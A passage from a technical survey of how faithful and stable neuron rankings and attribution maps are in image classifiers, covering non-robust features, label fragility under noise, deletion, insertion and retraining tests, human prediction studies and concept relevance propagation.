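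2. For each training image, pick a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every "dog" into "cat".
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the image as the new class.
4. Replace the original label with the new one. To a person, the image still shows a dog and the label is wrong.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

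| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.)

The bottom row is the most convincing, despite its lower accuracy. A network that had learned what dogs look like from those images would call every dog in the test set a cat. The trained network's 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, must therefore come from the invisible changes. With random labels, the visible shapes are nearly useless, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little information about them leaks into the altered images and explains a small part of the accuracy.

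The experiment also shows that the original network was using these features, since adding them changed its decisions. It doesn't show how much they contribute to the decision on an unaltered photograph, because an attack probably makes them much stronger than usual.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a network that had been trained on adversarial examples. An ordinary network trained on these images was accurate on normal test images and also resisted attacks fairly well. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. A network's vulnerability to attacks therefore depends partly on which features its training images contain.

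According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had doubted these results later replicated and extended them. But the results do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". A fragile response may therefore be a useful feature or an error.

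Recent work has looked for non-robust features outside deliberate attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that robust networks classify better than ordinary networks do, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks. If that is right, networks also use these features on everyday photographs, and sometimes make mistakes because of them.

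Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. A ranking that left out fragile neurons might therefore produce clearer image patches by omitting some of the evidence the network uses.

Activation precision may not even exclude non-robust features, because it measures stability under random noise rather than under worst-case changes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes non-robust features as weaker and more numerous than robust ones. If many of them are also spread over a large area, as Faint's is, neurons that detect them could rank near the top. The link to neurons is uncertain because Ilyas and colleagues studied features of whole images, and a network may spread one such feature over many neurons.

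### What happens when sensitive neurons change

Zhang and colleagues studied the neurons themselves. They measured a neuron's *sensitivity* by how much its activation differs between an image $x_i$ and an adversarial version $x_i'$, averaged over images and over the $D$ positions in its map:

$$\text{sensitivity}_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1D\,\lVert a_k(x_i)-a_k(x_i')\rVert_1$$

Scaling down the activations of the most sensitive 10% of neurons in VGG-16 made accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images collapse as the scaling factor fell from just below 1 to about 0.7. Doing the same to an equal number of less sensitive neurons had little effect. The network therefore depended heavily on some of the neurons that a stability ranking would put last.

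Activation size may explain part of the difference. Sensitivity is an absolute change, so neurons with large activations tend to score higher, and cutting a large activation by 30% removes more signal. Zhang and colleagues also defined a version that divides the change by the neuron's activation, but they used it to compare layers. Ranking the neurons by that version, or comparing neurons with similar activations, would have made the test fairer.

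How stable a layer looks can also depend on the kind of disturbance. In the ordinary network, the relative change caused by an attack grew from layer to layer, but under random noise it peaked at layer 3, dropped suddenly and then rose again.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make sensitive neurons steadier. They started from adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training images, and added a penalty for any difference between a neuron's activations on the clean and the altered image. They applied the penalty to different sets of neurons in layers 8 to 13:

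| Neurons stabilised | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |

The gains were modest, but stabilising sensitive neurons worked better than stabilising random ones, which did more harm than good. This suggests that sensitive neurons carry useful information that training can make more reliable, so discarding them would be a mistake. Even the best of these networks was about 5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network, as we'd expect if some fragile features help with normal photographs.

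### Neuron labels that change with noise

A neuron's explanation can change while the neuron stays the same. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tested two methods of naming neurons by adding random noise to the probing images that both methods need. Network Dissection is the concept-matching method that Bau and colleagues used, and MILAN generates a short description of the image regions that excite a neuron most.

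Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale changed MILAN's descriptions of 28% of the neurons in layer 13 of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, but Network Dissection's labels for only 6%. Raising the noise to 0.05, which was still invisible, increased these shares to 42% for MILAN and 18% for Network Dissection.

Labels in earlier layers changed less. In layer 7, the weaker noise changed none of Network Dissection's labels, and the stronger noise changed fewer than 1%. Random noise may therefore have little effect on labels for neurons in the layers that Lengerich and colleagues used, at least with this method.

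Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. Srivastava and colleagues changed Network Dissection's label for 96% of the neurons they tested in layer 13 by altering fewer than 10% of the probing images, and each pixel by at most 4 out of 255.

Some of the changes in MILAN's descriptions are trivial, such as "plants" becoming "green grass", and others are serious, such as "birds" becoming "human faces". Srivastava and colleagues counted both kinds, because they treated a description as changed whenever an automatic similarity score fell below a cutoff. The network's weights stayed the same in either case, so an ablation on clean photographs would have given the same result before and after. The naming methods choose the highest-scoring of many candidates, so a small change in the scores can change the choice when two candidates are nearly tied.

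Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose reporting a set of possible names instead of one. Their method repeats the naming on many random resamples of the probing images and builds a set that contains the right concept with a chosen probability. They also calculate how far a measured match between neuron and concept can be from its true value. For a match measured by simple accuracy on $n$ images, with $C$ candidate concepts, the error is at most

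$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all the concepts at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.023. Two concepts whose measured matches differ by 0.01 are then too close for this guarantee to separate. For intersection over union, only images that contain the concept or activate the neuron count towards $n$, so names for rare concepts are less certain.

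Adding more images of the same kind does not fix a misleading set of probing images. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron named "lung opacity" that actually responds to a hospital's markings on X-rays. If the markings and the disease always appear together in the probing images, every resample will support the wrong name, and the explanation will be stable but unfaithful.

### Attribution maps that change with noise

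Attribution maps have a similar problem. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, randomly raised or lowered every pixel in 512 ImageNet photographs by 8 on a 255-point scale. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The broad shape of the maps changed little, so a patch cut around the bright area might stay much the same even though the ranking of its pixels changed.

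Changes designed to alter the explanation could move the bright area somewhere else entirely. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the bright area moved to a cloud above the truck, but the network still predicted "trailer truck".

These maps were not wrong. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at one exact image, and the sensitivity really is different at the altered image. For a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$, the gradient of a smooth score $S$ changes by approximately

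$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. A weighted sum has no second derivatives, which is why the maps of Faint and Spot never change. The instability of a gradient map thus measures how sharply the network's response curves near the photograph. It is a reason not to generalise from one map, but not evidence that the map is unfaithful.

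A stable map is not necessarily faithful either. In the panda test, the guided backpropagation map was stable because it hardly depended on the decision. Deconvnet maps may also be more stable than gradient maps under noise for a reason unrelated to faithfulness, since noise flips a pooling switch only when the two largest values in a block are close.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" for a property closer to faithfulness. It measures how often the network keeps its prediction when more of the input is added to the part an explanation highlights. This tests the network's decision rather than comparing two maps.

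### Using a stability ranking

An analyst should first measure influence by ablation, then use a stability ranking to judge how dependable the evidence is. If an influential neuron is unstable, the explanation should include it and warn that a slightly noisier photograph could produce a different decision. An engineer could then try to stabilise that neuron in training, as Zhang and colleagues did. The explanation should leave out stable neurons that don't affect the output.

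The stability test should use the disturbance that matters in practice. For a drone's person detector, that might be fog, blur or low light, and a neuron that is steady under 10% pixel noise may fail in any of them. Random noise is a poor substitute for a deliberate attack, however many noisy copies the analyst makes, because it will almost never push thousands of pixels in the one direction that reverses a neuron like Faint.

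## Testing region maps against features known to matter (2019–2026)

Even when a ranking identifies an influential and stable neuron, the analyst still has to trace it to the right part of the photograph. An easy check is to measure how much the region overlaps the object, as APPLE's localisation score does. But this check does not involve the network, so in the pavement example it would reject the correct patch and accept a patch showing the woman's legs.

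Overlap also reveals little when the network does use the object. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. For each of five misclassified photographs, they made one attribution map for the correct sign and one for the sign the network chose. All ten maps fell on the hand, so each would score well for overlap without showing why the network chose the wrong sign.

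A better test must involve the network. Researchers either change the pixels and see how the output changes, or build images in which they already know which features the network must use.

### Deletion and insertion

In 2018 Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures that researchers still use, called deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the attribution map.
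2. Replace the top few per cent with something neutral, such as grey or a blurred copy of the picture, and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Repeat with the next pixels until none of the original picture is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If $x_{-q}$ is the picture without its top-ranked fraction $q$ and $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the result is

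$$\text{deletion area}=\int_0^1 p_c(x_{-q})\,dq$$

Suppose that removing the pixels a quarter at a time, highest-ranked first, lowers the probability from 1 to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under the curve is then 0.2. If removing them in random order gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.5. A smaller area is better because it means the prediction depended on the pixels the map ranked highest.

Insertion starts from the neutral picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. The two measures can disagree when a region is sufficient but not necessary for the prediction. For example, if there is paving on both sides of the woman and either side is enough for the network, removing the left side changes nothing, but restoring it alone brings back the prediction.

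The main weakness of both measures is that the altered pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the first network failed because it had never seen such pictures.

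### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They make an attribution map for every training and test photograph, replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each, train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and measure its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should drop sharply. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed, and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 networks.

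Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods that did much better both make 15 noisy copies of the photograph and a map for each copy. One then averages the squares of the maps, and the other takes their variance. Averaging the maps without squaring them, which is more common, did worse than using a single map.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed, whether they were selected using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients or a third method.

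These poor results for guided backpropagation don't prove that its maps miss what the original network used, because retraining produces a different network, which can learn from whatever is left. In the pavement example, if we removed all the paving and trained again, the new network would learn to recognise people or shop fronts, and its accuracy would stay high. The test would then count the paving as unimportant, although the original network depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features cause this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last of them disappears.

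They checked their method by fitting a linear model to artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. A strong random disturbance affected all 16. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model it held until they reached the informative features. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

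But the original model may have depended on the 12 features. Suppose one feature is the signal plus a disturbance, and another is the disturbance alone, so the best model subtracts the second from the first. The second feature has no information about the label, but fixing it at a constant spoils the prediction because the disturbance no longer cancels. A retrained model can do without it if other features reveal the disturbance. Retraining is therefore a good way to locate information about the label, but a less direct test of how a particular network uses it.

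The shape of the removed region affects the result as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that ignore the network completely, using photographs of 200 species of bird:

| Share of the photograph removed | Accuracy after removing scattered random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
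| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels, but it cannot reconstruct a beak that has been removed completely. A map that marks solid areas will therefore score better than one that marks isolated pixels, whether or not it is more faithful.

Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring existing maps. Blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it cannot add information about the network to a map. Yet blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three collections of photographs, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* contains a smaller example of the same effect. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method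 until the researchers smoothed that method's maps, and then the two performed about equally.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better score while losing all its information about the network. For example, suppose each picture has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the first pixel is the label. An informative map marks whichever pixel a given network relies on, which may be the second if the network is badly trained, while an uninformative map always marks the first. Removing the first pixel always removes the information about the label, so the uninformative map scores better.

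Comparing with random pixels, as the original test did, does not control for this. The control should be a region of the same shape as the highlighted one, elsewhere in the picture.

### Planted features and removable parts

All these tests are difficult because nobody knows in advance what the network uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues addressed this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022) by leaving the network only one useful feature. They changed the labels of a data set so that the original contents of the pictures no longer predicted them well, and added an alteration, such as a watermark, that did. A network trained on these pictures can be highly accurate only by using the alteration, so a faithful map should mark it.

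Suppose a coin toss decides each photograph's label, and every photograph labelled "heads" gets a watermark in one corner. Without using the watermark, a network would label only about 50% of new photographs correctly. A network that gets 98% right must be using the watermark, and a map that instead highlights a bird in the middle of the photograph is wrong, however sensible it looks. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested saliency maps this way and found several deficiencies.

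This procedure gives the clearest result of any test here, but only for networks trained on altered data. A watermark is a strong, simple feature in a small area, so a method that finds it may still fail on an ordinary network that combines fur, outline and background. A method may also mark the watermark only because it has sharp edges, which some methods mark in any network. To rule this out, researchers can add a second watermark unrelated to the label and check that the map doesn't mark it.

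FunnyBirds, a data set that Robin Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the problem of grey squares by using computer-generated birds. The software assembles each bird from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and can redraw the same bird without one of them, leaving no hole in the picture. The researchers measure a part's importance by how much the network's output changes when that part is removed, then compare this with the importance that an explanation assigns to it.

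As with neurons, removing one part has no effect if another part can replace it, so a map that correctly marks both will look wrong. Also, results on cartoon birds may not carry over to photographs, where the background is harder to separate from the object.

The ranking of methods can reverse when they are tested against known answers. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, trained networks on artificial data with five features. The output was the sum of the absolute value of the first feature, the cube of the second, the exponential of the third, a sine wave of the fourth and a little noise. The fifth feature had no effect. They then tested how well three methods recovered each feature's part in the sum. Their own method scored 0.989 out of 1, an estimate of Shapley values 0.966 and integrated gradients 0.922. Integrated gradients also gave the fifth feature more credit than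 the other two methods did. On nine real data sets without known answers, they instead measured how well each method predicted the effect of setting a feature to its average. Integrated gradients had the best score on all nine, tying for first on one.

The first measure favors NObSP, which was built to recover whole functions, and the second favors integrated gradients, because it closely resembles the calculation that method performs. The known formula describes the data rather than the network, so the comparison is fair only if the network learned that formula accurately.

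### The same maps under different tests

Several studies from 2026 applied such tests to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM gives each channel $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer a weight $\alpha_k^c$, the gradient of class $c$'s score with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with zero, which gives the map $\max(0,\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k)$. Finally, it enlarges this map to the size of the picture.

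Ahmed and Syfullah tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs of hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, did the same on 200 photographs of diseased and healthy plants. The two networks are similar in design, with about 0.3 million weights each, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the pictures:

| | Hand signs | Plant diseases |
| --- | --- | --- |
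| Deletion area, two kinds of map (lower is better) | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.356 and 0.340 |
| Deletion area, random order | 0.211 | 0.225 |
| Insertion area, two kinds of map (higher is better) | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.932 and 0.925 |
| Insertion area, random order | 0.605 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, the maps did clearly better than random order in both the deletion and insertion tests. For plant diseases, they did worse than random order in deletion and only slightly better in insertion.

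Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it. Removing a compact region leaves much of the diseased tissue intact, whereas random removal damages tissue across the whole leaf. This explanation is plausible and fits the hand-sign result, because a hand is small and removing it leaves nothing to recognise. Random removal also produces a speckled picture unlike anything in the training data, which may have contributed to the drop.

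They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for these pictures. That conclusion favors the maps, since insertion is the test the maps passed, though by only 0.02 to 0.03. Restoring random pixels already gave 0.902, so even a good map could not score much higher. Covering a region of the same shape elsewhere on the leaf would be more informative. If that lowered the probability as much as covering the marked region did, the marked region would be no more important to the prediction than the other one.

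Ahmed and Syfullah also multiplied each hand-sign photograph by its map, leaving only the marked region visible. Surprisingly, the predicted probability fell more with the sharper maps. The average drop was 97% with Grad-CAM++, which marks the fingers tightly, and 54% with Grad-CAM, which marks the whole hand and some of its surroundings. They infer that the network uses the whole hand. That may be right, but hiding more of the photograph also makes it more unusual, so this measure favours broad maps.

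Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found the same preference in networks that label every pixel of a photograph. A version of Grad-CAM scored highest on insertion, which they attribute to its broad maps. The method that scored highest on deletion covers one square of the picture at a time and records how far the output falls. This gives it an advantage, because the deletion test works in much the same way.

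The size of the covered area can also determine whether a test distinguishes the methods. Caicedo and colleagues first changed single pixels, and every method they tested scored near zero. Grad-CAM and similar maps are coarse, so many neighbouring pixels have almost the same score and the order among them means little. The team then covered whole squares, 8 to 32 pixels wide, and measured the average drop in probability, where a higher score is better. Grad-CAM averaged 0.614, Grad-CAM++ 0.604, their own method 0.600 and Eigen-CAM 0.582.

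Eigen-CAM finds the main pattern in a layer's activations without using any class score, so its map is the same whichever class the analyst asks about. It still scored within 0.032 of Grad-CAM on average, and beat it on one network, 0.647 to 0.629. A map that only locates the strongest activity can therefore do well in this test, probably because most photographs have one main object and covering it hurts every prediction. Caicedo and colleagues report no random control for the squares, so it is unclear how much of a 0.6 score any reasonable map would get.

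Randomisation tests would not settle these disagreements. The maps for hand signs and for plant diseases both passed, because they lost their structure when the researchers randomised the final layers, but only one set also did better than random deletion.

### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

All the maps above explain class scores. For single neurons, the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people use an explanation to predict what the neuron will do. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and made two versions of each. They covered a 90-by-90-pixel square where this reduced the activation most in one version and least in the other. People then had to choose the version that activated the neuron more.

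The neurons came from nine layers of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each group of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of explanation, and two of the researchers took the test as experts:

| Explanation | Crowd workers | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Nine synthetic images that excite the neuron | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs that excite the neuron | 67% | 73% |
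| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did better than that without an explanation, presumably because covering something eye-catching is usually a good bet. Always choosing the version in which the main object was more visible would have been right 63% of the time. The explanations improved accuracy by only about 7 percentage points over people working without them, and by 3 or 4 points over the simple rule about objects.

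The condition with blurred photographs comes closest to showing an analyst a patch. Zimmermann and colleagues found each patch by trying every position of the square, so it was the part of the photograph that affected the neuron most. People saw nine such patches for each neuron, but did no better than people who saw whole photographs. An analyst with a single patch, from a backward map that may be wrong, has weaker evidence.

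The test is also limited because a fixed square may cover several features at once, and because the two versions sometimes activated the neuron to a similar degree. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference in activation was larger. It also varied a lot between neurons, a few of which people understood well.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a simpler task to test randomly chosen neurons from nine networks. People saw photographs that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and they did no better with the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

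That 80% is for the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs come from the extremes of the neuron's range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance if the explanations were synthetic images. People could recognise what activated a neuron most, but this told them little about how it responds to more ordinary photographs.

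Part of the 80% also didn't depend on understanding the neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. The ResNet-50 had looked easier to understand, with an original score of 83% against the transformer's 80%, but the transformer scores higher once each network's result on the repeated task is subtracted.

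Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to point to where a feature was active instead of choosing between two photographs. They used gradient times activation to pick the three most important features for the network's decision on each of 559 photographs. For each feature, people saw a synthetic image and nine photographs with heatmaps of where the feature was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86.

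The highest score belonged to a network trained in the ordinary way on labelled photographs. Four networks trained on broader tasks, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest pointing score, so an explanation can feel clear without helping anyone to predict where a feature is active. (The "correct" place came from another heatmap method, which covers random parts of the picture. A second such method gave broadly the same order of networks.)

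Human experiments are too expensive to cover a whole network, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed an automatic score that correlates well with people's performance in such experiments. They applied it to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable neurons.

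### Which tests cover patches from top-ranked neurons

The two 2017 papers include none of these tests. They scored patches by overlap, by the labels a patch classifier gave them, and by how well a new network learned from them. The last method is close to the reverse of the retraining test, because Lengerich and colleagues kept the chosen regions and discarded the rest, and it has the same limitation.

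Later studies come close to testing such patches, but each differs from the 2017 methods in an important way. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) prunes the network separately for each photograph before making a gradient map. In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, its maps and Grad-CAM did clearly better than the other methods. The maps still explain a class score through all the remaining neurons together, so they do not show whether any one neuron's patch is right.

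| Test | Closest case to a patch from a top-ranked neuron |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of three photographs and recorded the strongest neuron's activation and the class probability |
| Insertion | Maps of class scores |
| Removal and retraining | Maps of class scores from networks pruned for each photograph |
| Planted features | Shah and colleagues found the filters that responded to a planted blue square, but did not trace them back to patches |
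| Removable parts | Explanations of a classifier's output |
| Predicting the effect of covering a patch | Randomly sampled neurons, with patches found by covering the photograph |
| Pointing to where a feature is active | Top-ranked features in Colin and colleagues' study |

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract the features in the last row from the networks' activations, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. These features are therefore not neurons in the sense used here, and people would probably find neurons harder to locate.

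The 2017 patches would not be difficult to test directly. For each top-ranked neuron, an analyst could cover its patch and record the neuron's activation and the class score. As controls, the analyst could separately cover a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere on the object and the patch of another active neuron. If the neuron's activation falls much more when its own patch is covered than when either control is, the trace is probably right. If the class score falls by the same amount in all three cases, the test has not shown that the patch contains evidence more specific than the object itself.

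## Region maps restricted to chosen neurons (2021–2026)

The two 2017 methods calculated a neuron's importance and its image patch separately. The deconvnet did not use the class score, so it would produce the same patch whether the neuron supported "person" or counted against it. Later methods connect the class, the neuron and the region in one calculation. An explanation is still correct only if the output depends on the chosen neuron, the marked pixels activated that neuron, and the analyst has correctly named what those pixels show.

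### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by adding a filter partway down the backward pass:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the activations.
2. Start from the score of one class, such as "person", and ignore the other classes.
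3. Pass the score down one layer at a time. Divide the relevance of each unit among the units below it, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation.
4. At a chosen layer, add up each neuron's relevance over all positions and rank the neurons. Keep the relevance of one or a few of them and set the rest to zero.
5. Continue down to the pixels.

The relevance that lower unit $i$ receives from unit $j$ above it is

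$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\;m_j\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the lower unit's activation, $w_{ij}$ the weight between the two units and $R_j$ the relevance of the upper one. In the filtered layer, $m_j$ is 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for the others. In every other layer it is 1, which gives ordinary LRP.

Suppose neuron A's filter covers two pixels, with weights 2 and 1. At one position these pixels show paving and a shoe, and at another they both show a wall. Every pixel has a value of 1, so A's activation is 3 at both positions. Neuron B responds only to the shoe, with an activation of 2. The "person" score is twice A's activation at the paving position, minus its activation at the wall position, plus B's activation, which makes 5. The "living room" score is twice A's activation at the wall position minus its activation at the paving position, which makes 3.

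| Map | Paving | Shoe | Wall | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Person", all neurons | 4 | 4 | −3 | 5 |
| "Person", neuron A only | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| "Living room", neuron A only | −2 | −1 | 6 | 3 |
| Deconvnet from neuron A, either class | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

For "person", A's map marks the paving as evidence for the class and the wall as evidence against it. For "living room", it does the reverse. The deconvnet gives the wall as much weight as the paving and the shoe combined, regardless of the class.

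The total of A's map for "person" also equals the drop in the score if we removed A. This is true only when the scores are weighted sums, which a deep network's scores are not. However, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the rule above gives the gradient times the input in networks of ReLU and max-pooling layers. A neuron's relevance is then its gradient times its activation, the score that best predicted the effect of removing single filters in the test by Dhamdhere and colleagues. Melander and colleagues compute the same kind of map directly from gradients. They multiply the output's derivative with respect to each activation in a channel by that activation's derivative with respect to each pixel and by the pixel's value.

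### Good rankings and poor maps

The rule that ranks neurons well draws poor maps. Positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the map's sign alternates from pixel to pixel. Variants of LRP reduce this by treating the two kinds of contribution separately. Gibaru and Nyiri compared several on VGG-16:

| Rule | Share of the score left to the biases | Faithfulness | Rank correlation between the maps for the top two classes |
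| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above (gradient times input) | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Positive contributions only | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Positive contributions doubled, negative ones counted against | 32% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | – |

To measure faithfulness, they blurred small squares of 200 photographs, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant, and compared how much the network's output changed. The variants do far better on this test, partly because it rewards maps that cover the object, as Gibaru and Nyiri point out. But the variants rank the pixels in the same order for the winning class and the runner-up. Sixt and colleagues' result on converging signals would lead us to expect this for the positive-only rule.

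Filtering by neuron solves only part of this problem, because the class does not affect the calculation below the filter. For a single activation, the class can change only the strength and sign of the map. For a whole neuron, the class can also change the map's shape, but only by giving more weight to some of the positions where the neuron is active, as with the paving and the wall. Two neurons active at the same position may still have very similar maps. Concept relevance propagation therefore clearly improves on the deconvnet at showing where a class used a neuron, but much less at showing what the neuron detected there.

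The analyst chooses the rule. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the method to a network that takes DNA sequences as input. It uses the gradient-equivalent rule in every layer but the first, because that rule preserves the total and has no settings to tune.

### Examples chosen by relevance

To show what a neuron detects, Achtibat and colleagues add example photographs in which the neuron has the highest relevance to a class, and hide everything outside its relevance map. The usual approach is to choose the photographs that activate the neuron most. For a group of neurons in layer 10 of a VGG-16, the most activating photographs suggested white strokes, but the most relevant ones showed that the network used these neurons mainly for written characters.

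Mapping neurons separately can reveal evidence that a single map doesn't show. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary LRP map mainly highlighted the head. But the most relevant neuron responded to a dotted texture, and its evidence came from the bird's torso.

Four neurons in VGG-16's last convolutional layer respond to buttons and keys, and their activation maps for the same photograph looked partly alike. But when Achtibat and colleagues computed relevance for "remote control", the two neurons for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for typical laptop keys had negative relevance. Computing relevance for "laptop" on a photograph of a laptop almost reversed the signs. The fourth neuron had little relevance to either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". A deconvnet could not have shown these differences between classes. Achtibat and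 colleagues did not check the results by removing the four neurons, though the sign of a gradient is usually a reasonable guide to the effect of a small change.

They did remove neurons in a different case, where the LRP map highlighted a watermark on a photograph of a safe. They took the 20 most relevant neurons in that area and set them to zero one after another. The watermark neurons helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. One of them was also relevant to "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose training photographs often carry similar watermarks, and to "puma", where it responded to the whiskers. Deleting that neuron to stop the network from using watermarks could therefore damage its recognition of pumas, a risk that an analyst could not have seen from a single patch with white lettering.

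The most systematic evidence is a user study with a planted feature. Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Online workers, 25 for each kind of explanation, had to judge whether the border had affected a prediction:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
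| Concept relevance propagation with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

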